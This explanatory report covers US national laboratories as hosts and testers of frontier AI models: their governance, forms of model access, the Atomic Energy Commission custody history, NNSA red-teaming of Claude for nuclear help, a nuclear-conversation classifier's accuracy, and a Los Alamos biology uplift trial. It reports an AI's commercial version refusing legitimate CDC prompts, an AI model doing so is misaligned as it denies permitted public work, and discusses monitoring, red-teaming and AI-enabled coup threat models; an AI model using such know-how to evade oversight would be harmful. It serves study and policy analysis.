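# US Department of Energy National Laboratories as Hosts for Frontier AI Models

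## What the national laboratories are and what hosting a model means

The US Department of Energy (DOE) has 17 national laboratories, research centres that work on energy, basic science, computing and nuclear weapons. The oldest date from the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Since 2024, several laboratories have also tested and used frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. Some laboratories buy access to these models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and some run them on their own supercomputers.

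Developers normally choose who sees a new model first. Some officials and researchers want a public body to have early access, because the newest models can help with tasks such as breaking into computer systems. Early access means using a model before its general release, or using a version that the developer never releases generally. The choice of public body is unsettled, and the candidates include defence departments, intelligence agencies and scientific laboratories. The case for the laboratories depends on what sort of institution they are.

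### Owners, contractors and chains of command

DOE's Office of Science oversees ten of the 17 laboratories, according to the department's *Office of Laboratory Policy* page. These science laboratories, which include Argonne, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Berkeley, do mostly unclassified research. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semi-autonomous part of DOE responsible for the nuclear stockpile, oversees the three weapons laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Other DOE offices oversee the remaining four.

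Most people who work at the laboratories are not federal employees. The government owns the sites, but contractors manage every laboratory except the National Energy Technology Laboratory, as Higinbotham explains in *DOE Overview*. The University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley, for instance, and a Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia. *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, from the DOE Office of Science, traces the arrangement to the Manhattan Project, which needed scientists and engineers quickly and got them through universities and companies. Congress kept the arrangement in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. DOE sets the research objectives and the rules on security, safety and spending, and the contractor handles daily operations. If a contractor performs badly, DOE can replace it without breaking up the laboratory.

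Nearly all the laboratories are federally funded research and development centres under procurement law, which Gallo (2026) describes in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a briefing for Congress. Such a centre may receive sensitive government data and companies' proprietary data that an ordinary contractor would not get. In return, it must work objectively, avoid conflicts of interest and disclose its activities to its sponsoring agency. It may not use its special access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts, so an AI developer that gives a model to Livermore is not giving it to a commercial rival, although the ban does not cover the parent company of the contractor that runs the laboratory. Federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply, which helps the laboratories recruit specialists whom a government department would struggle to attract.

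Observers disagree about how much independence this leaves the laboratories. DOE staffs a field office beside each centre. In a 2013 report cited by Gallo, three think tanks from across the political spectrum complained that hundreds of these officials were double-checking decisions that belonged to laboratory managers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has nearly the opposite concern. It has listed DOE's contract management as a high-risk area since the early 1990s, and since 2009 has focused that warning on NNSA and DOE's environmental clean-up office.

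Congress set the weapons laboratories' chain of command by law. Under *Title 50—War and National Defense* (govinfo edition), employees of an NNSA contractor take no direction from any DOE official outside NNSA except the Secretary of Energy. The Secretary can delegate authority over NNSA's head only to the Deputy Secretary (NNSA Act, Department of Energy copy, 2024), but can appoint any delegate to direct intelligence and counterintelligence work. Darío Gil, the Under Secretary for Science, directs the Genesis Mission, the department's AI-for-science programme (Department of Energy, *The Genesis Mission*, 2025). On a plain reading of the statute, he cannot give orders to a scientist at Los Alamos. Such an order has to come from NNSA or the Secretary.

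The Secretary of Defense has no place in either chain of command, but the Pentagon is a large customer at some laboratories. It paid for about 28 per cent of Sandia's federally funded research in the 2025 fiscal year and 18 per cent of Livermore's, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federally financed R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers*. At Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, the share was only about 3 per cent, because DOE pays for most of the work there. Among the science laboratories, the Pentagon's share was about 2 per cent at both Argonne and Lawrence Berkeley, but nearly 15 per cent at Pacific Northwest.

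### How the weapons laboratories differ from the science laboratories

The three weapons laboratories spend more on research and development than the ten science laboratories combined. In 2025 the three spent about $10.9 billion and the ten $8.5 billion, based on adding up the entries in the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Total and federally financed R&D expenditures*. Basic research, which seeks knowledge without a particular application in mind, made up about 6 per cent of the weapons laboratories' spending and 54 per cent of the science laboratories'. At Lawrence Berkeley it was over 90 per cent. Livermore received $2.3 billion for weapons activities alone that year, according to the Department of Energy's *Laboratory Table* (2025).

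Universities and non-profit organisations run all ten science laboratories, while the same statistics class the managers of all three weapons laboratories as industrial. The two kinds of laboratory also differ in who may work on what. Much of the work at a weapons laboratory requires a security clearance, the government's formal permission to see secret information up to a stated level. Some of that information is Restricted Data, the legal category for facts about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, the production of the nuclear material in them and the use of such material to generate energy. Staff handle it on a classified network, which the government has approved for secret information and keeps separate from the public internet. A visiting university chemist can use a computer at Argonne for open research and publish the result, but could not use a classified machine at Los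 Alamos.

The weapons laboratories also study materials, disease and energy, and some science laboratories do security work, as the Pentagon's spending at Pacific Northwest suggests. So when a company announces an agreement with "the national laboratories", the work could be open research, weapons research or both.

### Three forms of access

A developer can give a recipient, the public body that gets the model, very different amounts of control. The amount depends mainly on who holds the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever has them can run the model without the developer.

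| Form of access | Who can see the queries | Who can withdraw the model | Who installs updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat or programming service that the company runs | The developer, within the terms of its contract | The developer | The developer |
| Government cloud enclave | The agency; the developer cannot, in the best-documented case | The agency and the cloud provider | The cloud provider, after it and the agency approve |
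| Weights on the laboratory's own machine | The laboratory | The laboratory and the officials above it | The laboratory, with files from the developer |

With a company-run service, each question travels to computers that the developer or its cloud supplier operates. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the safeguards on the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. They detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful in real time and sometimes intervene. They can also obstruct legitimate public work. In 2025, the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public-health agency, and Anthropic and its partners then had to arrange access that suited the agency's mission. A laboratory that studies dangerous pathogens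 could expect the same difficulty.

Such a service can also become unavailable for reasons unrelated to the customer. Claims Journal (2026) reported that US export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026. A public customer of a company-run service therefore depends both on the developer and on how other government agencies treat the developer.

A government cloud enclave is a set of computers that a commercial cloud provider reserves for government customers under government security rules. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security work, through Anthropic's partner platforms since March 2025. The court found that Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitoring cannot block an answer. Anthropic sets conditions of use, including a ban on mass surveillance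 of Americans. These conditions exist only in the contract, because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them and cannot directly see what the Pentagon does with the model.

Updates in an enclave need the consent of both the government and the cloud provider, according to a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, which LLMBase summarizes in *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026). Anthropic was in litigation with the Pentagon and had reason to stress how little it could do, so the court's finding carries more weight. Government lawyers had first argued that Anthropic kept a back door into deployed models, but by August 2026 they had retreated from that claim. The court's finding concerns the developer, however. The cloud provider still owns the machines and could stop them, so an agency in an enclave depends on the cloud provider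 instead of the developer.

A laboratory has the most control with on-premises hosting, in which it runs the weights on a computer it controls. Los Alamos began running OpenAI models this way in 2025 on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network that researchers from all three weapons laboratories share (NNSA, 2025). Queries stay inside the network. A developer can still see some of the work by sending staff. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), OpenAI promised a selective review of nuclear-security uses and advice from its researchers who hold security clearances.

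Holding the weights has drawbacks. Isolation from outside networks makes it harder for a vendor to fix bugs or correct harmful behaviour after deployment, as DevX points out in *Anthropic Says Pentagon-Deployed AI Immutable*. The laboratory needs a large computer and has to guard the files, because a thief who copied them could run the model too. A developer that cannot switch off a hosted model can still decline to supply the next one, and a laboratory's model may go from the best in existence to mediocre within a year. Researchers with the weights can retrain a model and examine its internal workings, which a chat account does not allow, but present methods explain only part of what they find. In the Anthropic case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

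### Why a government would want a model early

Developers use their strongest models internally before anyone else can. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, calls these "undisclosed models" and argues that they are a loophole in national-security policy, because the best systems are the ones companies have just finished training. Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, became an example in 2026. The company withheld it from the public on safety grounds, as Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). At first only Anthropic's staff and a few customers could use it, and the company later gave partners access for defensive work. The Effective Altruism Forum post *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* calls the restriction sensible because it gave people time to repair vulnerable systems. The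 restriction also meant that a private company decided who could use a tool for finding unknown security holes.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the most detailed case for concern. It argues that a few people with exclusive access to far more capable AI could gain decisive advantages in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use them to seize power. It recommends sharing frontier systems with several stakeholders so that no small group has these abilities alone. Guaranteeing a public body the use of these systems would be one way to do that. OpenAI accepts part of the premise, writing in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that representative government should decide how society manages frontier risks, "not … private companies acting alone".

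Davidson and colleagues name senior government officials, as well as company insiders, among the people who might gain exclusive access, so their argument does not favour government as such. If a developer gave its best model to one secretive agency and nobody else, more people would have access, but the danger they describe would remain. Their reasoning supports giving access to several recipients who do not share a superior, and it implies that the character of each recipient matters.

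Public discussion often conflates purposes for access that call for different institutions. One purpose is testing a model for danger. A tester needs access before release, often with the safeguards turned down so that refusals do not hide what the model can do, and needs staff who can recognise a dangerous answer. For nuclear weapons, that means people with clearances for Restricted Data, most of whom work for or with NNSA. The government already spreads the testing across agencies. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that an interagency group called TRAINS draws on the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, among others. A tester does not need to keep the model afterwards, and one that wants to keep it may have mixed motives, because an agency that hopes to exploit a dangerous ability has a reason not to disclose it. James reports in *White House considers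 mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* that while the White House was considering mandatory vetting of new models, it was also asking whether they could give the Pentagon and intelligence agencies offensive cyber capabilities.

Public work, such as the research the Genesis Mission supports, needs many users, good data, and a service that stays available from year to year. The science laboratories suit this work well because outside researchers can join their unclassified projects. A company-run service or a cloud enclave may be enough, and getting a model a few months after the developer's own staff does less harm here than it would to a safety test.

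The third purpose, serving as a check on the developer, is the hardest to meet. The recipient needs a model close in strength to the one the company uses internally, on terms the company cannot revoke, and the freedom to report what it learns. The weapons laboratories have a legal advantage in reporting. Under the statute published on govinfo, the rules on who commands their staff may not be read to stop any contractor employee there from communicating technical findings from authorised work to DOE, the President or Congress. Still, the laboratories belong to the executive branch, so they offer little protection if the executive and a developer act together. A Livermore physicist, for example, may lawfully tell Congress what a model can do, but the Secretary of Energy decides whether to renew the contract of the contractor that employs her. Davidson and colleagues' *AI-enabled coups*, as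 summarised by Forethought, recommends technical capacity in the legislature as well as in the executive.

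## Civilian custody of nuclear weapons, 1946 to 1967

At the end of 1946 the army handed its atomic bombs to the Atomic Energy Commission, a new civilian agency, which kept at least some of the country's nuclear weapons until 1967. Congress abolished the Commission in 1974, and DOE took over its weapons laboratories in 1977. The 2025 order that began the Genesis Mission invokes the Manhattan Project, but the Commission's history is more relevant to who should hold a frontier model, because the Commission held weapons that the armed forces badly wanted.

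### The contest over the Atomic Energy Act

The War Department, which then ran the army, drafted the first proposal, the May–Johnson bill (Nuclear Museum). The bill reached Congress in October 1945. It would have put every form of atomic energy under a commission of soldiers and civilians and punished breaches of secrecy with up to ten years in prison (Garisto, *December 1945*, 2021). The commissioners would have worked part-time. Serving officers could have joined them or filled the two senior full-time posts, according to the Pentagon's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy).

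General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, told the House that only government control with sweeping powers could prevent misuse. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, found the bill acceptable despite some misgivings. Many scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge did not. The Chicago group recruited a law professor, Edward Levi, who objected that the bill presumed to decide how scientists could best do research.

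President Truman had backed May–Johnson but withdrew his support as opposition grew. In December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill. In a letter of 1 February 1946, Truman said he wanted the bill to require full-time civilian commissioners, make the government the only owner and producer of fissionable material (the uranium or plutonium that makes a bomb explode), and protect independent research (Truman Library, 1946). Groves objected to the bill's weak security provisions, the small military role and civilian custody of the weapons, according to Atomic Archive. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. Security remained a concern, and espionage at the laboratories later helped to persuade Congress to create NNSA.

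The Pentagon history gives three reasons civilian control won. Scientists would cooperate more readily with civilians, other countries would find a civilian agency less alarming, and the constitution favoured putting such a powerful force under civilians who answered to the President. Many scientists preferred civilian control partly because they expected military control to prolong the arbitrary decisions and uncomprehending bureaucracy of the war years. That is a good argument for civilian management of research, but it does not establish that civilians should also store the bombs.

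The Act still gave the armed forces a role. A Military Liaison Committee advised the Commission and monitored its weapons work, and a military officer had to head the division responsible for military uses. The Act also let the President direct the Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces whenever he thought national defence required it. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* points out that this clause concerns custody, meaning physical access to the weapons, and does not mention their use. The Commission had no veto over custody or use.

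### Who held the bombs

Early bombs had a nuclear core, a capsule of fissionable material, that stayed separate from the rest of the weapon until shortly before use. Until 1950 the Commission held both parts, except for short loans for military training. In April 1947 Truman was shocked to learn that the country had only about 13 bombs, none of them assembled, and no competent teams to assemble them.

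The Commission held the nuclear bombs, and the Air Force had the aircraft to drop them. To use a bomb, the President would have ordered the Commission to release it to the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, a joint military organisation, which would have assembled it and passed it to the Air Force.

On 21 July 1948, a month into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, James Forrestal, the first Secretary of Defense, asked Truman to end civilian custody of nuclear weapons. According to Wainstein's *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, a declassified study from 1975, Forrestal argued that dividing responsibility between two agencies risked confusion and delay during a surprise attack. He also argued that crews needed to handle the weapons, know their faults and trust them, and that the military could store them closer to where it would need them.

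David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, replied that the bomb was a unique instrument with the widest political consequences, and that his agency could inspect and improve it more efficiently than the military. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, had supplied the technical argument in May, when he told both sides that the bombs needed regular inspection and testing by highly skilled people, who could improve the design as they worked. He did not believe the military could learn to do this.

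Truman sided with Lilienthal two days later. Officially, he cited public policy, the link between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing system and the world situation. In private, he said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant-colonel" to decide when to drop a bomb, and he told Forrestal that the coming election had influenced him. His budget director, James Webb, described the services to Lilienthal as "competing, jealous, insubordinate" and thought giving them the bomb was a terrible prospect.

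Bradbury's argument weakened quickly. By 1950 the military had about 1,500 trained people doing inspections and routine maintenance under the Commission's supervision. At the Baker storage site, the Commission had 11 employees and the armed forces had roughly 500, including some 200 guards. The Commission could not have run its sites without military personnel. In March 1951 its chairman said custody had become an empty concept because the military was already doing so much of the work.

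### How the weapons passed to the military

The Commission made the first concession in March 1950, when it offered the Defense Department the non-nuclear parts of the stockpile. In June Truman approved the transfer of 90 assemblies, without cores, for training. After war broke out in Korea later that month, he let the armed forces store more assemblies overseas. By the end of July there were 89 in Britain, so in a crisis aircraft would have to fly only the cores across the Atlantic.

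Truman authorised the first transfer of complete bombs, nine of them, on 6 April 1951, and they went to Guam that June. No one had consulted Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor. Dean learned of the military's request on his own and called the White House, but Truman had already decided by the time they met that afternoon. Dean came away with the impression that the President would at least ask for the Commission's view before using a bomb.

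In September 1952 Truman approved a general rule that the Defense Department would have custody of all weapons outside the continental United States, and of as many inside it as "operational flexibility and military readiness" required. Eisenhower used that latitude in June 1953, when he approved sending cores to Guam and to aircraft carriers, and again in December 1954, when he approved large-scale dispersal, which meant moving weapons to the bases and ships that would use them. Wainstein gives the resulting division of the stockpile, which censors removed from the released copy of the Pentagon history.

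| Year | Weapons held by the Commission | Weapons held by the Defense Department | Military share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| 1951 | 429 | 9 | 2% |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | 1% |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 34% |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 39% |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 68% |

Eisenhower made an exception in August 1955 for weapons of more than 600 kilotons, roughly 40 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. These stayed in the Commission's custody even at military bases, so the Commission had to station civilian custodians at bomber bases and on ships. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, complained that this slowed the movement of weapons. Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, added that a civilian's presence on a ship, however well disguised, could reveal to an enemy what it was carrying. In 1956 the Commission began to let military officers act as its custodians,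 and from February 1957 they did so wherever the forces had dispersed these weapons. The commander of a bomber base could now hold its largest bombs on the Commission's behalf while commanding the crews who would drop them. Eisenhower ended the exception in February 1959.

The military's most persistent argument against civilian custody was speed. In 1953 the Commission estimated that an order to release weapons would reach a storage site 12 minutes after the President acted. Roger Kyes, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, replied that this assumed ideal conditions, and serious delays in a practice alert in June 1955 supported his view. In 1956 Eisenhower approved a system under which certain senior commanders could declare a defence emergency without asking him first, which would transfer every finished weapon to the military. The transfer gave commanders possession of the weapons but not general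 permission to use them, although Eisenhower also authorised their use in advance for the air defence of the United States. In 1960 a revised procedure moved the power to order the transfer from individual commanders to the Joint Chiefs or higher authority.

By 1966 the Commission was due to keep only about 1,800 weapons, or 6 per cent of the stockpile, at eight sites that the Defense Department ran. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed giving them up. The Pentagon history reports that the change would eliminate 36 posts and save the Commission $293,000 a year. President Johnson directed the transfer in February 1967, and in March the two agencies signed the agreement that carried it out. They continued to share responsibility for inspection, quality control and modification. By then many warheads were on missiles in silos and submarines, and the time for a decision had shrunk from hours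 to minutes, so a separate civilian custodian for each of those warheads would have made little sense.

### What Congress could see

The 1946 Act also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives. The committee could hold hearings, act on legislation and hire its own experts, and the Commission had to keep it fully and currently informed. In 1954, as weapons moved to the military, Congress extended that duty to the Defense Department.

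The department did not always comply. Late in 1960 a group from the committee, led by Representative Chet Holifield, toured American nuclear sites in Europe and learned that allied aircraft were standing on alert with complete American bombs attached. An American custodian stayed with each weapon, but the committee doubted that this satisfied the law, which barred foreign governments from possessing nuclear weapons. NATO's supreme commander, an American general, had decided on the alert in January 1960, and nobody had promptly told the committee, despite Congress's unusually strong right to information.

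After the visit, Holifield's group recommended fitting every weapon in NATO Europe with a permissive action link, a device that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without authorisation. This was a safeguard the Commission's custodians could no longer provide. The Kennedy administration took up the idea, and a presidential directive of 1965 called for the devices in all weapons assigned to NATO commands on the continent. The Pentagon history suggests that the committee's report may have decisively undermined the Defense Department's control of nuclear weapons, just after the department had won custody of them.

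The public saw far less than Congress. Researchers could not establish until 1999, when they used a declassified history, that the United States had stationed nuclear weapons in 27 countries and territories, according to the National Security Archive's *United States Secretly Deployed Nuclear Bombs In 27 Countries and Territories* (1999).

### Lessons for hosting AI models, and where the comparison fails

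Civilian custody lasted as long as presidents wanted it to. Truman protected the Commission in 1948 and bypassed its chairman in 1951, and the law allowed him to do both. Similarly, a DOE laboratory that hosts a model may be better at studying it than the Pentagon is, but the laboratory cannot refuse a president who wants the Pentagon to have a copy. The Commission's history therefore offers little support for spreading access among recipients with different superiors, because the Commission and the armed forces both answered to the president.

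Civilian custody also did little to limit the arsenal. In 1949 Lilienthal argued that the military had not justified a large increase in production, but he lost the argument. The stockpile grew from 13 weapons to more than 12,000 by 1959. It is harder to judge what civilian custody prevented. It kept the bombs away from feuding military services during the Berlin crisis, but nothing in either official history suggests that an officer would have used one without orders.

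Site Baker may offer the most practical warning, because the Commission kept legal custody of the weapons there after coming to depend on the military for nearly all the labour. A laboratory could end up in a similar position if it held a model's weights but depended on the developer's engineers to run the model, or on a military customer to pay for the computer.

The comparison also fails because model weights can be copied. When the Commission delivered a bomb to the Air Force, it had one bomb fewer, and officials could count what each side held. A developer that gives model weights to a laboratory still has its own copy, so putting a model in a laboratory does not keep it away from anyone else.

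An even larger difference is that private companies make and own frontier models, whereas the government already owned the bombs in 1946. The Act also gave it a monopoly on the material inside them. In his letter to McMahon, Truman called the disadvantages of that monopoly small compared with the danger of letting anyone else own such material. The custody dispute was therefore between two parts of the government, and the President could settle it with an order. No law like the 1946 Act covers frontier models, and a laboratory usually has to negotiate for access before it can take custody of one.

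Models are also useful every day, whereas a stored bomb served its purpose in a vault, where few people needed to touch it. Truman wanted private companies to develop peaceful atomic devices under licence, which was possible because the government could keep the dangerous material to itself. The same model weights may help a chemist plan an experiment and help an intruder break into a computer network, so a laboratory that locked them away would also lose their benefits.

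Daily use also removes the safeguard that made civilian custody meaningful in the 1940s, when the Commission employees who kept the cores could not use them because they had no aircraft. A laboratory that hosts a model on its own supercomputer can use it without anyone outside releasing it.

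## The laboratories as testers of frontier models, 2024 to 2025

Developers first brought frontier models to the national laboratories for testing. In 2024 Anthropic began working with NNSA to find out whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon, and OpenAI started a study at Los Alamos to test whether its models could guide an untrained person through a biology experiment. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had encouraged both efforts by telling DOE's laboratories to help evaluate frontier models (OpenAI 2024).

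A company can do much of its own testing in biology. Anthropic, for example, compared Claude's answers on laboratory problems with those of expert virologists and published the scores. Testing for knowledge of nuclear weapons is harder because many of the relevant facts are Restricted Data. A company's staff usually do not know the right answers, so they cannot tell a real secret from a confidently stated error. A weapons scientist with a clearance can, but cannot simply report the results to the company, because confirming that an answer is correct could itself disclose a secret. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) cites the sensitivity of nuclear information as the reason the government did this testing itself.

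### NNSA's tests of Claude

Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* first reported, in November 2024, that NNSA had started testing Claude 3 Sonnet that April. The testers red-teamed the model, attacking it as a malicious user would, to see whether it would help with weapons. They worked in a top-secret computing environment, and Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in one before. NNSA adapted methods that Anthropic had developed for other dangerous subjects. Wendin Smith, who ran NNSA's counterterrorism and counterproliferation work, spoke for the project, so the tests belonged to that part of the agency.

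The secure setting let the testers ask a wider range of questions. A weapons scientist may not type classified information into a public chatbot to see whether the model can supply the next step, but she can do so on a system approved for that information. If the model produces something sensitive, the answer also stays on that system.

The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and came to include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which NNSA was still testing months after Anthropic released it to the public in June 2024. By then, a serious finding could have led Anthropic to change its safeguards but not to delay the launch.

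Anthropic did not disclose the findings, but told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. In its 2025 progress report, the company gave detailed scores for hacking and biology, but on nuclear risk it said little more than that NNSA was evaluating Claude in a classified environment. It had good reason to withhold details, since a list of the weapons questions that Claude answered correctly would help a proliferator. But as a result, outsiders cannot tell a reassuring result from an alarming one that NNSA and Anthropic dealt with privately.

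Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the work. A week before it announced the tests, it launched a partnership with Amazon Web Services and the data-analysis company Palantir to supply Claude to American intelligence agencies. A successful trial in NNSA's top-secret environment would help Anthropic persuade other agencies that they could use Claude for classified work.

### The nuclear classifier

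In August 2025 Anthropic and NNSA announced an AI classifier that labels nuclear-related conversations with Claude as concerning or benign. Anthropic says the hardest part of the project was that NNSA could not share classified information and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations.

After a year of red-teaming, NNSA drew up a list of indicators that distinguish conversations about developing a nuclear weapon from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see, and they used it to build the classifier. Anthropic then used example prompts from NNSA to generate a test set of more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran these prompts, some harmful and some innocent, through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels.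 Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the process. NNSA could tell Anthropic that a label was wrong without explaining the weapons physics behind its judgement.

In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* pointed out that it labelled the other 5.2 per cent of harmful prompts as benign. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct, which press reports gave as 96 per cent accuracy.

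These figures are consistent only if nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, which leaves roughly 80 innocent ones in a set of about 300. A filter that wrongly flagged 3 per cent of innocent conversations would still have about a 9 per cent chance of making no errors on 80 of them, so the perfect score on innocent prompts is weaker evidence than it looks. Axios also reported that Anthropic used the synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. If it was tested on the same prompts it was trained on, the scores probably overstate how well it handles unfamiliar ones.

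False alarms matter more in real use, where almost everyone who asks about nuclear weapons is a student, a journalist or just curious. If one nuclear conversation in 1,000 were harmful, and the filter caught 95 per cent of those but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest, it would raise about ten false alarms for every harmful conversation it caught.

Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. Anthropic says the classifier performed well on live traffic, but its announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rates for that traffic. The only successful detection it describes is of harmful prompts sent by members of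 Anthropic's own red team, who did not know the classifier was running.

The company planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum's AI-Nuclear Workstream releases material only after experts have reviewed it, because publications on the subject could help an attacker.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, has a background in nuclear safety. She dismissed Anthropic's promise that Claude will not help build a bomb as "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal and the classifier serves no purpose.

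Khlaaf's argument is strong against any claim that the classifier prevents secrets from leaking, because neither Anthropic nor NNSA has shown publicly that Claude knew any. But the classifier sorts conversations by what the user appears to be trying to do. It can flag someone seeking help with a weapon even if Claude's answer would have been useless, and Anthropic can then investigate. A weapons programme also needs much ordinary physics, engineering and programming, and a model trained only on public text can help with those. The classifier could therefore still be useful, but its value depends on how much practical help Claude would otherwise give, which the published results do not show. Khlaaf's premise would not hold for a model that a weapons laboratory had retrained on classified data.

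For the classifier, Anthropic needed NNSA to identify which questions should cause alarm, and NNSA could do this without any right to keep Claude or use it for other work. The work still depended on the government's wider relations with Anthropic, and the order to stop using Claude interrupted it in 2026.

### The biology experiment at Los Alamos

OpenAI and Los Alamos announced their study in July 2024. Earlier research had found that GPT-4 gave people "mild uplift" in finding information that could help create a biological threat, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024). That research used written tasks, but a person who can describe a laboratory procedure may be unable to carry it out. In the new study, experts and novices would work at a laboratory bench with GPT-4o (OpenAI's latest model at the time) and an unreleased system that could talk to them in real time. They would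 attempt harmless procedures, such as putting foreign genes into bacteria or growing cells, as stand-ins for dangerous ones. The first task was to get genetically engineered *E. coli* to produce insulin, according to Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024).

The results appeared in December 2025. The experiment was smaller than planned and included no experts. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They randomly assigned five to use only the internet and five to use the internet and o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers.

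Each participant had about three days to insert a gene for proinsulin (which the body turns into insulin) into *E. coli*, get the bacteria to produce the proinsulin, and prepare a sample. The researchers then checked the sample with a mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their mass. Anyone who failed could try once more.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
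| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Test confirmed proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The group with o1 did better on every measure, but ten people are too few to show that o1 was the reason. Four people finished at the first attempt. If o1 had made no difference, random assignment would still have put at least three of those four in the o1 group about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which made it easier to finish without AI and so made any effect of o1 harder to detect. Romero-Severson and colleagues say their results are consistent with uplift but not statistically significant. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), a newsletter item from that July, had stated less cautiously that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors".

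In early trials, the researchers watched volunteers use a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, as the 2024 plan had envisaged. The volunteers found it distracting and relied on written instructions anyway. Its guidance also included pressing red buttons on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve the problem, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down. The researchers suggest that developers could limit misuse by making models refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment. Such refusals would also inconvenience the legitimate beginners whom OpenAI hoped to help.

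*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a later trial, the largest and longest randomised trial of whether language models help novices with complex biology in a physical laboratory. Its results also give reason for caution, because they indicate that strong scores on knowledge tests may overstate how much a model helps with practical work. Participants with and without AI rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

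Los Alamos took 17 months to go from announcement to published results. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that nobody can repeat such an experiment for every new model. They propose a few large trials, perhaps run by a consortium, to find out where AI helps people most, followed by automated tests based on those findings. A laboratory working this way could help people understand a danger, but it could not approve or block each release.

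The study was more independent of the developer than many company evaluations. Los Alamos paid for it from its own research funds, while OpenAI supplied the models and technical advice. The laboratory published each participant's result and a frank account of what went wrong. Los Alamos is a weapons laboratory, so its openness suggests that the secrecy around the Claude tests was due to their subject rather than the kind of institution that ran them.

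### How the 2024 memorandum divided the testing

On 24 October 2024, Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It broadly divided the testing of frontier models among the AI Safety Institute, a new body in the Commerce Department; the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications; and DOE.

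| Body | Risks it was to test for | Type of testing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | Cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, models acting on their own | Unclassified, before release |
| NSA | Offensive cyber operations | Classified |
| DOE, mainly through NNSA | Nuclear and radiological weapons | Classified and unclassified |

The institute was to be developers' main contact in government. Other agencies had to send it their test results within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules, and it would tell a developer if anyone found a serious danger. It could not lead the testing of models for nuclear risks, even unclassified testing. The Department of Energy announced in *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) that NNSA would lead that work for the whole government.

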